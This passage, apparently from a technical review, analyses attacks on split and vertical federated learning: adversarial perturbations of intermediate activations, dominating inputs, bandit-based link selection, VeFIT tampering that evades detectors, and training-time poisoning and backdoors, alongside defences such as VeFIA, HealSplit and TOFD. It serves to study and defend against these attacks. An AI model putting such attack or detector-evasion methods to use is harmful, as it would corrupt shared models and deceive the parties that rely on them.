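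Tishby and Zaslavsky used the limit to describe how well a network's performance carries over from its training data to new data from the same source. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) later proved what it describes as the first rigorous bound of this kind for learned representations. Both works concern ordinary new data, so neither fills the gap in the argument about attackers.

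### A check on handwritten digits

Mutual information is hard to estimate in large networks, so Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on a small one. It had three convolutional layers and a linear layer, and classified 99.42% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. They ran PGD on the pixels and on the output of the second layer, with ten values of ε, and estimated I(Y;T) by five published methods. The table shows some of the results.

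| ε | What PGD altered | Accuracy (%) | MINE | NWJ | CPC | CLUB | DoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Pixels | 98.68 | 2.01 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 9.88 | 27.44 |
| 0.01 | Activations | 98.89 | 2.08 | 1.31 | 2.26 | 9.88 | 27.88 |
| 0.06 | Pixels | 56.39 | 1.71 | 0.89 | 2.04 | 9.36 | 19.88 |
| 0.06 | Activations | 79.96 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 2.12 | 9.46 | 24.86 |
| 0.10 | Pixels | 1.22 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 8.61 | 5.08 |
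| 0.10 | Activations | 20.58 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 1.81 | 8.77 | 21.17 |

Accuracy and the estimates generally fell together as ε rose, and both were usually higher when PGD altered the activations. Zhang and colleagues take this shared trend as support for their theory, but acknowledge that the five methods gave different values.

The estimates of mutual information disagree widely. With ten labels, the true value can be at most 2.30 nats (ln 10), yet CLUB and DoE give values up to 27.88. Both methods estimate upper bounds, so these values do not contradict the limit, but they are less informative than the limit itself, which is known from the number of labels.

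The estimates are also a poor guide to accuracy. The NWJ estimate of label information in the activations was higher at 20.58% accuracy (0.97) than at 56.39% (0.89), and each of the other four methods produces at least one such reversal in the full results. Estimation error may explain some of them, but accuracy can also fall without any loss of information. If an attack made the network classify every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, all of those answers would be wrong, but anyone who knew about the swap could recover the correct labels. Something similar may have happened at ε = 0.10, where accuracy was 1.22%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

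The difference between pixels and activations might be due to their different scales. The network uses batch normalisation, which initially gives each channel of activations a standard deviation of 1, whereas MNIST's pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the activations kept a similar spread during training, the same ε was a smaller change relative to that spread than it was for the pixels.

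### Measurements at different depths

The stronger evidence for the claim about depth comes from attacks on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet152, which each have five blocks of layers. Zhang and colleagues attacked the outputs of the first, third and last blocks. The table gives success rates in percent for PGD and for Square Attack, which uses only class scores.

| Network | Attack | ε | Pixels | First block | Third block | Last block |
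|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| VGG16 | Square | 0.015 | 98.8 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| ResNet152 | PGD | 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152 | PGD | 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |
| ResNet152 | Square | 0.015 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 0.7 |

The attack success rate fell in every row as the cut moved deeper. Against PGD, however, a cut in the middle of the network helped only when the perturbation budget was very small. At ε = 0.015, moving ResNet152's cut from the first block to the third reduced the success rate by 0.6 percentage points. At ε = 0.012, PGD succeeded 99.0% of the time on both ResNet152's input pixels and its first-block activations, although Zhang and colleagues state that activations were always more robust than the input.

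The sharp fall at the last block has a simple explanation that does not involve information theory. After its last block, ResNet152 only averages each of 2,048 channels across the image and applies one linear layer. If no activation may change by more than ε, no average can change by more than ε either. The gap between the scores of classes a and b can therefore change by at most

ε · Σ|wₐ − w_b|

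where the sum runs over the 2,048 weights of each class. If the weights differed by 0.03 on average, an ε of 0.015 could change the gap by at most 0.92, which is too little to flip a confident prediction. After an earlier cut, many more layers remain that can amplify a small change. VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last block, which may be why PGD still succeeded there 35.2% of the time.

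The number of activations also falls with depth. In the standard VGG16, the first block outputs about 803,000 activations after pooling and the last about 25,000. A max-norm limit lets an attacker change each activation by up to ε, so a deeper cut allows less total change. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the image has only about 150,000 values and was the easiest target. The scale of the activations may also differ between blocks, and a fixed ε does not account for that.

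An interceptor with no limit on the size of its perturbation gains from a deep cut, because the formula above gives the exact change needed to make ResNet152 prefer any chosen class, and the attacker needs only the weights of one linear layer to calculate it. A deep cut also defeats much of the purpose of splitting, since the client does nearly all the computation.

### Compressing the activations

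Engineers can reduce the traffic across the cut by adding a bottleneck, a layer that outputs fewer activations, or by using fewer bits for each activation. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of training a bottleneck, two ways of saving bits (JPEG-style compression and quantisation, which rounds each activation to one of a few levels), and one method that combines a bottleneck with bit-saving.

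Only the four methods with a bottleneck gave consistent protection. At ε = 0.05, their average attack success rate was lower on the activations than on the pixels, by 79.07 percentage points for Square Attack and 87.22 for Triangle Attack. Methods that only saved bits showed much smaller gaps. The choice of attack may explain part of these gaps.

To test how the size of the bottleneck affects robustness, Zhang and colleagues compared the original ResNet152, which classifies 78.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with two compressed versions, one with a bottleneck of 12 channels (77.47% accuracy) and one with a bottleneck of 3 (70.01%). They attacked the activations with four algorithms at three values of ε. The attacks succeeded less often on the 12-channel version than on the original, but narrowing the bottleneck to 3 channels generally made the network easier to attack again. Zhang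 and colleagues attribute this reversal to the loss of accuracy, which is plausible because a less accurate network probably has more images that it only just classifies correctly.

The pattern reversed in one test, where the Momentum Iterative Method at ε = 0.03 succeeded 79.5% of the time with 12 channels and 75.0% with 3. Zhang and colleagues dismiss the difference because results vary with hardware and random seeds, but they put that variation at 2 to 3 percentage points, and the difference is 4.5. Three networks are also too few to locate the best bottleneck size. The original network has no bottleneck layer, so it differs from the 12-channel version in architecture as well as in the number of activations.

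Quantisation can stop a gradient attack from working without making the network much safer. Suppose the toy network rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before the server layers use it. The activations (0.1, 0.8) become (0, 1), and the score is still 0.5. A tiny change to either activation does not alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But lowering both activations by 0.36 gives (−0.26, 0.44), which rounds to (−0.5, 0.5) and flips the class with a score of −0.25. Without rounding, a change of just over 0.33 would have been enough, so rounding raises the required budget only slightly. An attacker who ignored the rounding when calculating the gradient would find the right direction immediately.

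Researchers call this effect gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, and it is why Zhang and colleagues avoided gradient attacks when they compared compression methods. It has misled researchers before. Earlier work had reported that classifiers trained with a bottleneck objective were more robust than adversarially trained ones. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) ran a range of white-box attacks on the inputs of such classifiers, found evidence of gradient obfuscation, and concluded that the bottleneck was not a strong defence by itself.

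### What a deeper cut does to each attacker

Moving the cut deeper gives the clients more layers and the server fewer. This makes some attacks harder and others easier, as the table shows. The measurements come from different networks and attack settings, so they can indicate whether a deeper cut makes an attack harder or easier, but not which cut is best.

| Attack or cost | Effect of more client layers | Measurement | Effect of a smaller representation |
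|---|---|---|---|
| Server imitates the client layers | Harder | Accuracy loss fell from 29.86 to 15.89 points on CIFAR-10 (Fan and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Interceptor with a fixed ε | Harder | PGD success fell from 50.3% to 6.5% on VGG16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Harder, until accuracy suffers |
| Interceptor with no limit | No protection | None needed, since the attacker can send any activations | No protection |
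| Client copies the server layers | Easier | Targeted success rose from 34.2% to 99.5% as the server went from 8 layers to 6 (*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*) | Not measured |
| Server reconstructs private images | Harder | Mean squared error rose from 0.0084 to 0.0212 (*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*) | Harder |
| Client's computation | Higher | Client's weights rose from 29,424 to 124,912 in the same experiment | Slightly higher, for the added layer |

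A deeper cut helps a malicious client because it gives the client more trained layers to build on. An attacker that trained a whole VGG-11 from scratch reached only 49.64% accuracy, about 21 percentage points less than one that used the same 1,000 images and the 3 client layers available when the server held 8. At the same cut, the server's layers are harder to copy when the task is harder. On CIFAR-100, with 5 layers on the server, the copy was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the original.

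Reconstruction matters to robustness because it can give a malicious server approximately matched pairs of images and activations. Fan and colleagues' server lacks such pairs, and compares its own images with activations from unrelated ones. A server that could reconstruct a client's images could pair them with the activations it had received and train its substitute on those pairs. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack that itself learns from fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and activations. An attacker with those pairs could also use them to imitate the client layers, though the paper does not test this.

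Mutual information is a better tool for studying reconstruction than for studying adversarial examples. An attacker reconstructing an image can rescale the activations freely, so it doesn't matter that mutual information ignores scale. The relevant quantity is I(X;T), how much the activations reveal about the whole input, rather than I(Y;T). *How Breakable Is Privacy* estimated I(X;T) at successive blocks of two CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that it fell with depth, as did the quality of reconstructions. In the ResNet, skip connections slowed the decline within each block.

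An attacker can still reconstruct much of the input when the cut is deeper. In the reconstruction experiment in the table, increasing the clients' share of a 20-layer ResNet from 9 layers to 15 raised the typical error only from about 0.09 to 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the attack still recovered recognisable images. Reconstruction was easier with twice as many filters in each layer and harder with half as many, which is another reason to send fewer activations.

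With 15 layers, the client held 46% of the network's weights but did roughly 77% of the computation, counted in multiplications, because early layers apply each weight at many more positions in the image than later layers do. The paper tested no deeper cut because another block would have given the client more weights than the server.

*How Breakable Is Privacy* combines more client layers with a narrow output to reduce this burden. Its design, SiftFunnel, ends the client layers in a funnel that reduces the number of channels to a quarter and then further, sometimes to two. Compared with an existing defence, it increased reconstruction error by about 30% and reduced the burden on the device almost twentyfold, with an average accuracy loss of 3%. The experiments concern reconstruction, but Zhang and colleagues' 3-channel network suggests that such a narrow cut could make the activations easier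 to attack if accuracy falls.

Which of these effects should decide the cut depends on whether the clients receive the complete network after training. If they do, the operator can place the cut as deep as their hardware allows. The choice is harder if the operator keeps the server layers private. The malicious client's attack on VGG-11 was weakest when the clients held only 3 layers, but *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* notes that existing defences against reconstruction become unsatisfactory below that number, so moving the cut any earlier would expose the clients' data.

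## How one participant can control a prediction that combines several clients' features

In vertical split learning, where clients hold different features of the same cases, the server predicts the class probabilities p from everyone's activations together:

p = f₀([h₁, …, h_M])

Here h_m = f_m(x_m) stands for client m's activations and f₀ for the server layers. Much of the literature calls this arrangement vertical federated learning. A dishonest client, or an interceptor on its link, controls only one of the M parts, and whether the honest clients can override it depends on how much weight the server layers give to each part.

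### Why one client can outweigh the others

Suppose a bank and an online shop jointly score loan applicants. The server adds a contribution from each and approves the loan if the total is positive. The bank's contribution lies between −2 and 2, and the shop's between −1 and 1. Whenever the bank contributes more than 1, the server approves the loan even if the shop contributes −1, so the bank decides many cases alone even though both parties are honest. A dishonest shop could also force an approval by sending activations that contribute more than 2, if the server accepts them.

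Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, measured how often honest data have this effect. They split images between two clients and paired one client's part of an image with the other client's parts of different images. An input counts as dominating if at least 95% of these pairings produce the same label. The table shows the percentage of ordinary inputs that were dominating for the client with the larger share of each image, or for both clients where the shares were equal.

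| Larger client's share of the features | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 and 0.9 | 2.6 and 7.2 |
| 57% | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| 61% | 20.5 | 31.0 |
| 64% | 50.4 | 31.3 |
| 68% | 72.4 | 36.2 |
| 71% | 94.3 | 47.6 |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 98% on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10 regardless of the split, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the imbalance. The imbalance does little harm while every client is honest, because most of a digit is usually enough to recognise it. But a dishonest client with 71% of each digit can send its part of a different image, and the model will usually predict that image's class, so the client doesn't need to craft an adversarial example.

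### Altering activations on some of the links

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, studied an interceptor who can read and change the messages on at most C of the M links. The interceptor sees the server's predictions but knows neither the server layers nor the activations on the other links.

The perturbation budget limits the change in each activation to β(ub − lb), where ub and lb are the largest and smallest activations on the corrupted links for that case, and β is between 0 and 1. This makes budgets easier to compare across networks with different scales than a fixed ε would. In the toy network, the activations (0.1, 0.8) have a range of 0.7, so with β = 0.3 each may change by 0.21, which can lower the score by 0.21 × 1.5 = 0.315. If the activations were ten times smaller and the server's weights ten times larger, the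 limit would be 0.021, and the score could still fall by 0.315. However, the corrupted links share one range. If one client's activations run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, a β of 0.3 lets the interceptor change either client's activations by up to 3, which is three times the second client's entire range.

To choose the change, the interceptor estimates a gradient from the server's answers using NES, one of the score-based methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on a single link. It adds random vectors δⱼ to its current change η, submits each result, and calculates the loss L from the probabilities that the server returns:

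∇L ≈ (1/σn) Σⱼ δⱼ L(η + σδⱼ)

Here n is the number of trials and σ sets their size. Yao and colleagues use the vectors in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, to cancel the part of the loss that does not depend on the trial.

In the toy network, the interceptor can find the gradient's direction with four queries, using the score in place of the loss. If it tries the directions (0.5, 1) and (1, −0.5) and their opposites, the score changes at a rate of 1 along the first direction and 0.75 along the second. Multiplying each direction by its rate and averaging gives (0.625, 0.3125), which points exactly along the true gradient, (1, 0.5). With hundreds of activations, a few random directions give a much rougher estimate, and the interceptor needs a new estimate for every step. The experiments allowed 2,000 queries per case.

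### Choosing which links to corrupt

An interceptor who can corrupt two of seven clients' links has 21 pairs to choose from and doesn't know in advance which has the most influence. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pair of links is one machine, and its payout is the attack success rate on a batch of cases. Trying poor pairs wastes attacks, but an interceptor who settles on a pair too early may miss the best one.

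A standard solution is Thompson sampling. For each pair, the algorithm draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the pair's average success rate so far, then attacks through the pair with the highest number. The curve narrows as the pair is tried more often, so the algorithm keeps testing uncertain pairs and seldom returns to clearly poor ones.

The new algorithm, E-TS, also temporarily sets aside unpromising pairs. After each trial of a pair, it records the pair's best success rate so far. If the average of these records is below the leading pair's mean success rate, it sets the pair aside. Suppose the leading pair has a mean success rate of 60%, and another pair has achieved 20%, 35% and 30% in three trials. The second pair's best rates so far were 20%, 35% and 35%, which average 30%, so the algorithm sets it aside.

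Yao and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials of such uncompetitive pairs stays below a fixed limit however long the attack lasts. For competitive pairs, it can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for every inferior pair under plain Thompson sampling. The advantage may fade in a very long attack, because a pair's best result can only rise, so a pair that occasionally does well by chance will eventually count as competitive.

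In one test, seven clients each held a strip of 28 × 4 pixels from every FashionMNIST image. E-TS settled on an inferior pair at first, but after 140 rounds it consistently chose clients 1 and 7, the best pair, while plain Thompson sampling was still switching between pairs. Each round attacked 128 images with up to 2,000 queries each, so 140 rounds could take up to about 36 million queries, which would give an operator who counted queries plenty of time to notice the attack.

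The search also needs a warm-up period in which it considers every combination. With a warm-up of only 20 rounds for the 21 pairs, E-TS settled on an inferior pair. Yao and colleagues recommend two to five rounds per combination. Their largest test had 3,276 combinations (3 links out of 28), which would require at least 6,552 warm-up rounds under this rule.

### Success rates and defences

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on six data sets. They divided credit records among six or seven clients (the paper gives both numbers), the Real-Sim data set among ten, FashionMNIST among seven and CIFAR-10 among eight. In Caltech-7, six clients each held a different numerical description of the same photographs, and in IMDB, six each held some of the sentences of a film review. Across these data sets, the attack produced a label the attacker chose in 38% to 99% of cases, and some label other than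 the original in 41% to 99%. Success varied considerably with the choice of links. On FashionMNIST, raising β above 0.3 made little further difference.

They also tested three defences on FashionMNIST. Randomised smoothing added noise to the activations and took a majority vote over 100 predictions. Dropout randomly switched off 30% of the server's neurons. Manifold projection passed the activations through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean activations, before the server layers used them. All three reduced the success rate of targeted attacks at β = 0.3. Against untargeted attacks at β = 0.1, smoothing and dropout helped only slightly, while manifold projection reduced the success rate by between 35% and 72%. Some attacks still succeeded. The interceptor estimates its gradients from the defended service's outputs, so it can adapt to the autoencoder without knowing it is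 there.

### Inputs that override every other client

A perturbation designed for one case often fails on the next, because the other clients' activations are different. Pang and colleagues looked for a single input from one client that fixes the prediction for almost every case. They call it an adversarial dominating input and define it by the condition

Var(f(x_A*, x_B)) ≤ ε

Here x_A* is the attacker's input, f is the score for a target label, and the variance is taken over the other clients' data x_B. The bound ε limits how much the output varies, not the size of the attacker's change.

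Dominating inputs must exist if the attacker can send values of any size. In the example of the bank and the shop, if the shop contributes 10, the total lies between 8 and 12 whatever the bank contributes. The sigmoid function, which converts scores into probabilities, turns these totals into 0.9997 and 0.999994, so the bank's data can change the result by less than 0.0004. When the attacker is limited to a certain range of values, the proof by Pang and colleagues holds only under further conditions, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a particular network has dominating inputs in that range.

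To find an input that controls the joint prediction, the attacker starts with an ordinary input and 20 sample records of the other client's data. For each record in turn, it changes its own input to make the target label more likely and to reduce the other client's saliency, which measures how strongly that client's features affect the output. Twenty records are enough because the changes required for different records point in similar directions. On MNIST, changes built from only five directions controlled the prediction for more than 80% of the other client's inputs.

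The attacker may change its input freely or, in a stealthier version of the attack, only within the variance of each feature. Variance is an odd limit because its size relative to the feature depends on the unit of measurement. Recording an income in cents instead of euros makes the number 100 times larger but the permitted change 10,000 times larger.

The table compares the stealthier attack with other inputs. It gives the percentage of the client's inputs that dominated at least 95% of the other client's inputs. The attacks in the last two columns used only the predictions that the system returned. In the last column, the attacker knew only the range of the other client's features and drew 20 random records from it.

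| Data set | Ordinary inputs | Random inputs | FGSM | Attack with sample records | Attack without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE (images and text) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 14.9 |
| Credit | 25.0 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Vehicle | 0.9 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 87.1 | 57.2 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 33.9 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 91.3 | 69.3 |

The CIFAR-10 result is striking because random inputs never dominated there and inputs made with FGSM rarely did. The result on credit records is much weaker, because random inputs did almost as well as the attack. Pang and colleagues regard some of the dominating inputs in the ordinary credit data as false positives. An input can look dominating without having much influence when a system chooses between two answers and gives most customers the same one.

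Defences against ordinary adversarial examples did little to stop dominating inputs. When the attacker had exact gradients, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 98.9% to 97.9%. Retraining on known dominating inputs disabled 94.0% of them on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on MNIST, with almost no loss of accuracy, but Pang and colleagues doubt that this prevents an attacker from finding new ones. Retraining also works by giving the honest client more influence, which that client could later abuse.

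They also warn that an attacker could collect most of the payment for a prediction if the system pays clients according to their influence. On NUS-WIDE, the attacker's estimated share rose from 49% to 86%, although this estimate uses saliency, which the attack directly manipulates. A client cannot gain this way if the buyer pays per record, which Huang and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement.

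Some clients hold links between cases, such as payments between accounts, and process them with a graph neural network, which combines each account's features with those of its neighbours. Such a client can change an account's activations by adding or removing links, without changing the account's own record. Suppose the client's layers average the risk scores of an account's contacts. If three contacts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. Adding five contacts that each score 0.1 lowers it to about 0.36. Even if every client is honest, a customer might lower the average in the same way by making five small payments.

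### Tampering with data and layers at inference

VeFIT, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2025, is the attack mentioned earlier in which a client behaves honestly during training and then uses a substitute model to distort its own features and layers. It requires no predictions from the service. The attacker is a data party, such as a payment company, that supplies features to a task party, such as a bank. Only the bank holds the labels and receives the predictions. The data party searches for a fixed change to its features and new weights for its client layers that minimise

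λ₁‖ĥ − h‖₂ − λ₂ log(1 − p(y))

Here h is the honest activations, ĥ is the altered ones, and p(y) is the probability that the substitute assigns to the correct label. The first term keeps the altered activations close to the honest ones, and the second penalises correct predictions. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. The attacker uses the same alterations for every case, so the attack causes no noticeable delay.

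| Data set | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97 | 54.22 |
| Card fraud | 97.97 | 48.64 |
| Medical images | 97.26 | 61.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99 | 34.67 |

These figures are for an attacker that tampers with every case. The average drop given earlier is in percentage points. On the first two data sets, which have two classes, the attack reduced the system's accuracy to roughly that of guessing. Some of the damage may come from losing the data party's features, which make up about half of the total. Huang and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions would be if the data party sent random activations instead.

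VeFIT's main advantage over random activations is that it is hard to detect. When the data party tampered with half of the cases, three existing detectors found 29% of the altered ones on average, and about 53% of their alarms were correct, compared with 50% if they had flagged cases at random. The detectors were designed to catch tampering during training, which tends to disturb the activations more.

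The attack requires many labels. The experiments used 10% of the training labels, about 3,500 on CIFAR-10, and assumed that the data party could infer them from the gradients it received during training. VeFIT also isn't designed to produce a particular wrong answer, so it is better suited to sabotage than to fraud.

### Auditing a hidden sample

Huang and colleagues also propose a defence, VeFIA, which recomputes some of the data party's work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The procedure is as follows:

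1. Before training, the protected area records a hash of the data party's data, a short code that changes if the data change. After training, it records a hash of the approved client layers.
2. For each batch of predictions, the task party secretly sends the protected area a random selection of cases to check.
3. The data party computes activations for the whole batch on its ordinary hardware. Meanwhile, the protected area verifies the hashes and computes the first client layers for the selected cases, and a separate coordinator computes the rest.
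4. The task party compares the two sets of activations. Any difference reveals tampering.

If the data party tampers with a fraction K of N cases and the task party checks a fraction W, the probability of catching at least one altered case is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When N is large, this is close to 1 − (1 − K)^(WN) if the task party checks only a small fraction. Checking 50 cases when 5% are false catches the attacker about 92% of the time.

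Huang and colleagues chose W so that the checks finished at the same time as the ordinary computation and caused no delay. They report that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability once the data party alters more than 5.4% of cases. The 5.4% figure is an average of four very different thresholds. For card fraud, where the task party could check 39.6% of cases, the threshold was about 0.01%. For CIFAR-10, where it could check only 0.35%, or about 50 images, the measured threshold was 11.2%, while the formula gives 16.15%. Random sampling should follow the formula closely, so the measured value may be lower because there were too few trials to confirm a probability as high as 99.99%.

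The audit offers little protection against occasional fraud. If the data party alters a single case, the audit detects it with probability W, which is only 0.35% on CIFAR-10. The hashes also can't reveal data that was already false when the protected area first recorded it. A few such records among thousands would hardly affect accuracy, although Huang and colleagues argue that earlier tampering would spoil the training and lead the task party to reject the model. New customers and updated records would need fresh hashes, which gives the data party another opportunity to lie.

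The audit requires suitable processors at the data party and a coordinator that does not collude with that party. VeFIA trains the client layers to reveal less private information to the coordinator, which lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on average.

### What a service could withhold

The attacks rely on different kinds of access, some of which an operator could remove.

| Attack | Predictions the attacker must see | Repeated predictions | Data needed |
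|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chosen links (Yao and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Up to 2,000 per case | None |
| Dominating inputs (Pang and colleagues) | Scores for the sample records | Many, with the attacker's own input changing each time | 20 records, or the range of each feature |
| VeFIT (Huang and colleagues) | None | None | About 10% of the training labels |

The attack on chosen links depends most on which queries the server accepts and how much information it returns. Yao and colleagues assume that the server accepts repeated queries so that clients can try again after a lost message. An honest client would resend the same activations, so the server could store the first version and refuse any that differ. It could also return only the predicted label, which would force the attacker to use slower methods. Authenticating messages would stop an interceptor but not a dishonest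 client. According to Yao and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues described a similar attack in 2022 in which a malicious client alters its own activations.

Sample records are harder to keep from an attacker. Pang and colleagues suggest that the dishonest client recruits a few of the other client's customers to submit chosen data and tell the attacker what it was. The version of the attack that uses no sample records still needs predictions for 20 random records, so someone would presumably have to get those records into the other client's database. The operator could limit how often it scores the same customer and send the result only to the party that acts on it. The accomplices would still learn whether they got the loan, but a yes or no reveals far less than a score.

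None of these restrictions affects VeFIT, whose attacker learns what it needs from the gradients that the server has to send during training.

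## How tampering during training creates later errors

Most of the attacks described so far alter the inputs to a trained network. A participant can also poison the training, so that the network makes errors even on unaltered inputs. With a backdoor, the errors appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in a photograph.

In the toy network, suppose a malicious client submits the activations (0.1, 0.8) with the false label B. The network had given class A a probability of 0.62, so the server's gradient for its own weights is 0.62 × (0.1, 0.8). With a learning rate of 1, which is large but makes the effect easy to see, w₂ changes from (1, 0.5) to about (0.94, 0.00). An honest client then submits the input (0.4, 0.5), whose activations are (−0.1, 0.8). Before the false label, the network would have given this input a score of 0.3 and predicted A. Now it gives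 a score of −0.09 and predicts B, although the honest client and its data had no contact with the attacker.

### The message each attack alters

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) sorts attacks on split federated learning by whether the malicious client falsifies its labels, input data, activations or client-layer weights. A malicious server can influence the client layers only through the gradients it returns.

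| Attack | Attacker | Message that changes |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | Client | Labels; in the U-shaped form, the gradients from the output layers |
| Altered input data | Client | Activations, because they depend on the inputs |
| Altered activations | Client or interceptor | Activations |
| Altered client weights | Client | Client layers sent for averaging or to the next client |
| Backdoor planted by the server | Server | Gradients returned to the client |

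In Fan and colleagues' attack, the server also alters the gradients it returns, but it does so to make later adversarial examples more effective and doesn't plant a trigger.

### Poisoned activations

A client poisons activations by sending z′ = f₁(x) + δ during training. An interceptor uses the same formula to change a single prediction, but when a client poisons training, the server also updates its weights using z′, so the effect remains in the model after the message is processed.

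If the server's weights change slowly, past gradients stay fairly accurate for a few steps, so the client can use them to choose a δ that raises the loss. However, raising the loss does not necessarily harm the network. The table shows the toy network after one training step with a learning rate of 1 and fixed client layers. In the rows with altered activations, the client moved each activation by 0.2 in the direction that raises the loss for the label it submits.

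| Activations sent | Label sent | Server weights afterwards | New score of the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.1, 0.8) | True (A) | (1.04, 0.80) | 0.75 |
| Altered (−0.1, 0.6) | True (A) | (0.96, 0.77) | 0.71 |
| True (0.1, 0.8) | False (B) | (0.94, 0.00) | 0.10 |
| Altered (0.3, 1.0) | False (B) | (0.79, −0.19) | −0.07 |

Altered activations do almost no damage when paired with the true label, because the server learns to classify a harder version of the same case. Defenders do much the same on purpose in adversarial training. When the label is false, the alteration increases the server's apparent error, so the server makes a larger correction in the wrong direction, and a single update flips the prediction.

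A client that can alter its activations without limit doesn't need false labels. Sending (−0.1, −0.8) with the true label A changes w₂ by the same amount as sending (0.1, 0.8) with the false label B. This matters in vertical split learning, where the server often holds the labels and the clients can't change them.

### Accuracy when a fifth of the clients are malicious

*HealSplit* proposes a defence of the same name against all these client attacks. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026), which came a year later and shares two authors with *HealSplit*, proposes a different defence. Both papers report tests on ResNet-18 trained on MNIST with 20% of the clients malicious (2 of 10 in *HealSplit* and 20 of 100 in *TOFD*). The table gives the network's accuracy in percent when every client had a similar mix of digits. Krum is an older defence from federated learning that keeps the update closest to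 its neighbours.

| What malicious clients altered | No defence (2025) | HealSplit (2025) | No defence (2026) | HealSplit (2026) | Krum (2026) | TOFD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 79.23 | 96.72 | 60.02 | 67.17 | 89.80 | 92.69 |
| Activations | 96.90 | 96.75 | 91.87 | 93.59 | 77.91 | 95.35 |
| Images | 10.12 | 96.86 | 10.73 | 91.28 | 91.96 | 92.92 |
| Client weights | 44.74 | 95.99 | 18.56 | 91.86 | 91.83 | 93.95 |
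| Labels and activations | 64.82 | 93.88 | 43.01 | 49.53 | 78.45 | 83.70 |
| Images and activations | 9.19 | 93.88 | 10.69 | 80.34 | 78.90 | 85.81 |
| Client weights and activations | 68.22 | 92.44 | 65.72 | 88.19 | 84.29 | 93.35 |

With no attack and no defence, accuracy was about 97% in the first paper and 96% in the second. Altering only the activations therefore did not lower the undefended network's accuracy in one paper and lowered it by about 4 points in the other. Combining altered activations with false labels lowered accuracy by 14 to 17 points more than false labels alone, the same pattern as in the toy network. Activation poisoning was more harmful when clients had different mixes of digits, lowering the undefended network's accuracy by about 19 points by itself.

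Some of the other results are odd. Altering the images of a fifth of the clients reduced the undefended network to guessing, far more damage than false labels did. The papers' definition of this attack sets no limit on δ, and Xie and colleagues list an "image update rate" of 10,000, so the images may have changed beyond recognition. In both papers, altering both the client weights and the activations did less damage than altering the weights alone. The two changes may have partly cancelled out, in which case an attacker who combines methods would have to coordinate them.

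The two papers' results differ most for HealSplit itself. Against false labels combined with altered activations, its accuracy was 93.88% in the first paper and 49.53% in the second, where it was only 6.5 points higher than with no defence and well below Krum's. The second paper used ten times as many clients and trained for 300 epochs instead of 100, which may account for some of the gap.

HealSplit's detection method suggests another reason. The server links each case's activations to their nearest neighbours and uses a version of the PageRank algorithm to score each case by how well connected it is. Poisoned activations tend to form tight clusters with few links to clean ones, so they receive low scores. HealSplit replaces them with synthetic activations after a separate model has checked that the replacements fit their labels. But the links depend only on the distances between activations,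 so if a client sends true activations with a false label, they will sit among clean neighbours and look normal. HealSplit's weak result against false labels in 2026 is what one would expect from this design, while the 96.72% in the first paper is hard to explain.

TOFD groups the activations by the label that came with them, so a 3 with the label 8 stands out among real 8s. It works in several steps:

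1. For each class, the server compares each client's activations with a running record of activations it has accepted. It marks clients that are unusually far from the record as suspicious.
2. An honest client may simply have unusual data. The server measures how much each trusted client's removal would shift the trusted group's distribution, and takes the largest of these shifts as its limit. It readmits a suspicious client if adding that client shifts the distribution by no more than this.
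3. For the remaining suspicious clients, it discards individual cases that lie far from the record and keeps the rest.
4. It trains a copy of the server layers on the discarded cases, then trains the real server layers to disagree with the copy on those cases.

An attacker who knows the readmission rule can keep its shift just inside the limit. When Xie and colleagues tested this, accuracy fell, but TOFD still did better than the other defences.

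Accuracy also fell as the share of malicious clients grew. When clients had different mixes of digits, TOFD's accuracy was about 92.5% without an attack. When attackers altered images and activations, it fell only slightly, to 91.04%, with 5% of clients malicious, but dropped to 79.09% with 25%. HealSplit's accuracy fell from 89.79% to 73.79% as the malicious share rose from 5% to 25%.

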